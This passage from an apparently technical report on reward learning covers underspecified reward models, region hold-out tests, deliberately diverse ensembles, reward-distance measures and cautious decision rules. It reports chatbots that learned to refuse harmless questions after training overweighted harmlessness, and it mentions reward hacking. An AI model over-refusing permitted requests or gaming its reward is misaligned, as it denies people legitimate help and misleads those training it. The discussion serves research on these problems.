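The two fits predict different values at almost every distance, but they lead to different choices only between 0.59 and 1.18. The robot's usual route passes at distance 1, so that is the distance to ask about. Another label at distance 0 would not help, because both fits already predict −1 there.

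Suppose the person scores the usual route −0.6. Both fits then give the route that value, and the robot takes the detour under either. But the score is only 1.4 times as likely under a length scale of 1 as under 0.5, so it is little evidence about which length scale is right. At distance 1 on the other side of the marked position, the fits still predict different values, −0.61 with a length scale of 1 and −0.13 with 0.5. A robot that sometimes passes on that side needs another label there.

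The third step matters because optimisation can lead a system to behave in ways that are rare in its training data. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes chatbots that learned to refuse harmless questions, such as one about yoghurt's health benefits, when training put heavy weight on harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model penalised them. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was correct.

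Accuracy on a public benchmark may not reveal such a problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the chatbot's own answers, which can differ a lot from those in a benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 was a much worse predictor of which reward model would train the better language model than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. RewardBench2 accuracy even correlated negatively with how good the trained language model was.

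For the fourth step, a designer can concentrate questions on features whose weights the labels don't determine. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives these features a separate prior centred on zero and keeps what the system has already learned about the others. Averaged over 20 test configurations, this did 13.0% better than a standard prior after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. If the method misclassifies a well-learned feature as undetermined, it discards useful information that the person then has to supply again.

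### Holding out whole regions

The usual test of a learned function is to hide some labels at random and check how well the function predicts them. This often misses errors that come from the prior, because most hidden labels have a close neighbour among the visible ones. With a visible label of −1 at distance 0.1, length scales of 0.5 and 1 give predictions of −0.98 and −0.995, which would both pass. Suppose the designer instead hides every label less than distance 1 from the test position. A visible label of −1 at distance 1 then gives predictions of −0.135 and −0.607, and comparing them with the hidden label at the test position can show which is more accurate.

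Researchers who make maps have studied this problem in detail. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) predicts response rates for small areas called tracts. It compares hiding random tracts, which leaves their neighbours in the training data so the model can infer much of the answer from them, with hiding a whole region, which removes the neighbours too. The gap between the two results measures how much the model relies on nearby tracts rather than on patterns that carry over to new places.

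When a region is held out for testing, points near its edge still have close neighbours in the training data. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found that random hold-outs made models look too accurate, and that leaving an unused strip between the held-out region and the training data gave the best error estimates.

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) shows that hiding large regions greatly overstates the error when the training points are already spread evenly over the area of interest. The hidden labels should be about as far from the training labels as the situations where the system will be used.

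For human values, a region can be a type of object, a room, a subject of conversation or a group of users. Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models, for example, did almost perfectly within one mathematics dataset but hardly better than guessing on another.

A designer can hold out the labels from a region only if the region has some. The feeding robot had almost no data from behind the head, so someone would have had to collect new comparisons there for this check.

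### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They showed how common the problem was in systems close to practical use, though the idea was not new.

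D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model. While few people have been infected, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. They found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

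They then trained image classifiers several times, changing only the random seed, and ran "stress tests" on unfamiliar kinds of images. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on these. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease also varied more in a region hold-out where the region was a type of camera absent from training (p = 0.007).

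Reward functions can differ in the same way. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred reward functions from a small language model trained to avoid toxic text, saving one after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these reward functions separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80 (the F1 score combines two measures of accuracy, and 1 is perfect), but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. However, the labels don't favor any one version, so the developer would be supplying part of the value.

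### Models that differ on purpose

Changing the random seed tests only a small part of the prior. If two seeds lead to different choices, the labels didn't fully determine the choice, but if they agree, either the labels determined it or the models may share an assumption, as when every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded lists. Similarly, a hundred Gaussian processes with a length scale of 1 would all assign the usual route a value of −0.607, regardless of what the person thinks of it.

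With a kernel, it is easy to make the members differ, because the designer can change the length scale directly. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, developed a method for neural networks. They train several networks on the same labels and add two penalties:

1. The first makes the networks respond to different things. A network's input gradient lists how much its output changes when each input changes slightly. For every pair of networks, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. If one reward function responds only to the distance to a laptop and another only to the position on the table, the penalty is 0. If both respond only to the laptop, it is 1.
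2. The second makes the differences meaningful. Without it, networks can satisfy the first penalty by responding to isolated pixels that never vary alone in real images. The researchers use unlabelled images to learn how real images vary, and penalise gradients that point in other directions.

The method was tested on collages of four small pictures. In training, all four pictures indicated the right answer, so a network could use any of them. In each test, only one picture indicated it. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test, in percent.

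| Training method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothing | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First penalty only, 1,024 networks | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Both penalties and fine-tuning, 8 networks | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained in the ordinary way had used only the handwritten digits, the easiest picture to learn. Ordinary ensembles failed for the same reason.

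In the second test, a classifier had to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept the hidden states of a pretrained network frozen and trained only a new output layer, much like the linear head of a reward model. With ordinary training, accuracy at new hospitals was 68.4% and hardly varied between seeds, so comparing seeds alone would have suggested that the labels determined what the classifier learned. The best of 12 deliberately different classifiers reached about 82%, while others did worse than the ordinary one.

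These figures depend on someone being able to identify the best classifier. A small sample from the new hospitals helped with that, while accuracy at the original hospitals did not. Accuracy on 1% of the new images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the full set. The same approach could work for reward functions, though Teney and colleagues tested only classifiers. A person could train diverse models, collect a few new labels where the models disagree, and use those labels to choose between them.

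### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Two reward functions can give different numbers in every state and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving.

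Comparing the behaviour that each reward produces avoids this problem but can miss important differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A, so the error appears only when A is unavailable and the system chooses C, the person's last choice.

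They propose a measure called EPIC. It first removes any shaping from each reward function R by calculating

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where a is the action taken, and E averages over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

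For rewards that depend only on the state, this reduces to correlating the two lists of values. If the five states in the report's first table are weighted equally, the distance between "bad near any laptop" and "bad near any object" is 0.44. If the coverage distribution leaves out the vase, the distance is 0, because the two reward functions differ only on the vase.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It matches the true reward in a maze, except that one rarely visited spot gives a higher reward than the goal. The table compares it with a reward learned by fitting scores. EPIC distances from the true reward are multiplied by 1,000.

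| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, both mixed | True reward earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scores | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the learned reward did when either kind of movement was used alone, even though an agent trained on Mirage did far worse. Only the mixture of the two included the misleading spot often enough to reveal the problem. The coverage distribution should therefore include the places a system would reach under each of the refitted rewards.

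Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much reward a system can lose by optimising the wrong function. The limit is proportional to a number K, which is at least 100 if the system makes a move 100 times as often as the coverage distribution includes it. The guarantee is then very weak.

EPIC is also limited because its averages include impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be unreliable for these moves, and its alternative, DARD, uses moves closer to possible ones. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that both measures become distorted when the data contain few of the possible moves. A grid of 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different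 moves. Their measure, SRRD, adds terms to correct for the missing moves.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's guarantee compares the loss with the overall size of the reward function instead of the difference between the best and worst results a system could achieve. Their proposed measures guarantee that a small distance means a small loss relative to that difference, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure. However, this STARC measure needs an estimate of future reward from every state, which Nyanhongo and colleagues consider too computationally demanding in large environments.

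Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward function to compare learned rewards with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the learned rewards by distance and putting more trust in larger groups, since more methods reached a similar result there. This is reasonable only if the methods have different priors. Otherwise the largest group may just reflect the most popular base model.

### When labels cannot settle the disagreement

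Sometimes the person is unavailable, has no opinion or cannot judge the situations in question. The system can then act cautiously, wait for a person or proceed on a stated assumption.

Caution means giving an uncertain option a lower value. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula:

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

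E averages over the possible rewards r, and a smaller β means more caution. The result approaches the average reward as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks towards zero. If the possible rewards are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The table applies these rules to the usual route before the person has scored it, with the two length scales equally likely.

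| Rule | Value of the route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.37 | Keeps the route |
| Full formula, β = 1 | −0.40 | Keeps the route |
| Full formula, β = 0.1 | −0.54 | Detours |
| Worst case | −0.61 | Detours |
| Mean minus variance/2β, β = 0.1 | −0.65 | Detours |

The last rule gives a value lower than either fit predicts, because a distribution over two possibilities is nothing like a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, since the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. They also note that with five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

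If the true value of the usual route is −0.135, each cautious detour is unnecessary and loses 0.365, while if the true value is −0.607, each trip on the usual route loses only 0.107. With these numbers, the detour is worth taking only if the designer thinks the longer length scale is much more likely, or wants to avoid the worse outcome even if the average loss is higher.

Caution also depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards where its models or its human raters disagree, and explicitly assumes that this uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. Models with the same prior can break that assumption by agreeing where they are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) offers a way to test whether reward models that report upper and lower limits for each score are accurate, and whether their stated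 confidence is justified. That test would be more informative on whole held-out regions than on random comparisons.

Deferring to a person avoids guessing but takes their time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network management system that is uncertain whether the operator would approve a change of route. The system should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation. In the detour example, a robot told which length scale is right would average −0.318 a trip, compared with −0.371 if it always kept the usual route, so the answer improves the average by about 0.05 a trip. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.5 for the person, asking gives a net benefit from the tenth trip, provided that the robot stores the answer.

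Stating the assumption takes the least effort. The designer could write, "The robot avoids positions up to 1.18 from a marked one because we chose a length scale of 1. Nobody has labelled any position more than 0.59 away." D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit statements of expected behaviour that a test can prove wrong, and a user can see from this one where to make the next correction. But until someone reads it and makes that correction, the robot will keep taking the detour, whether or not the person wants it to.
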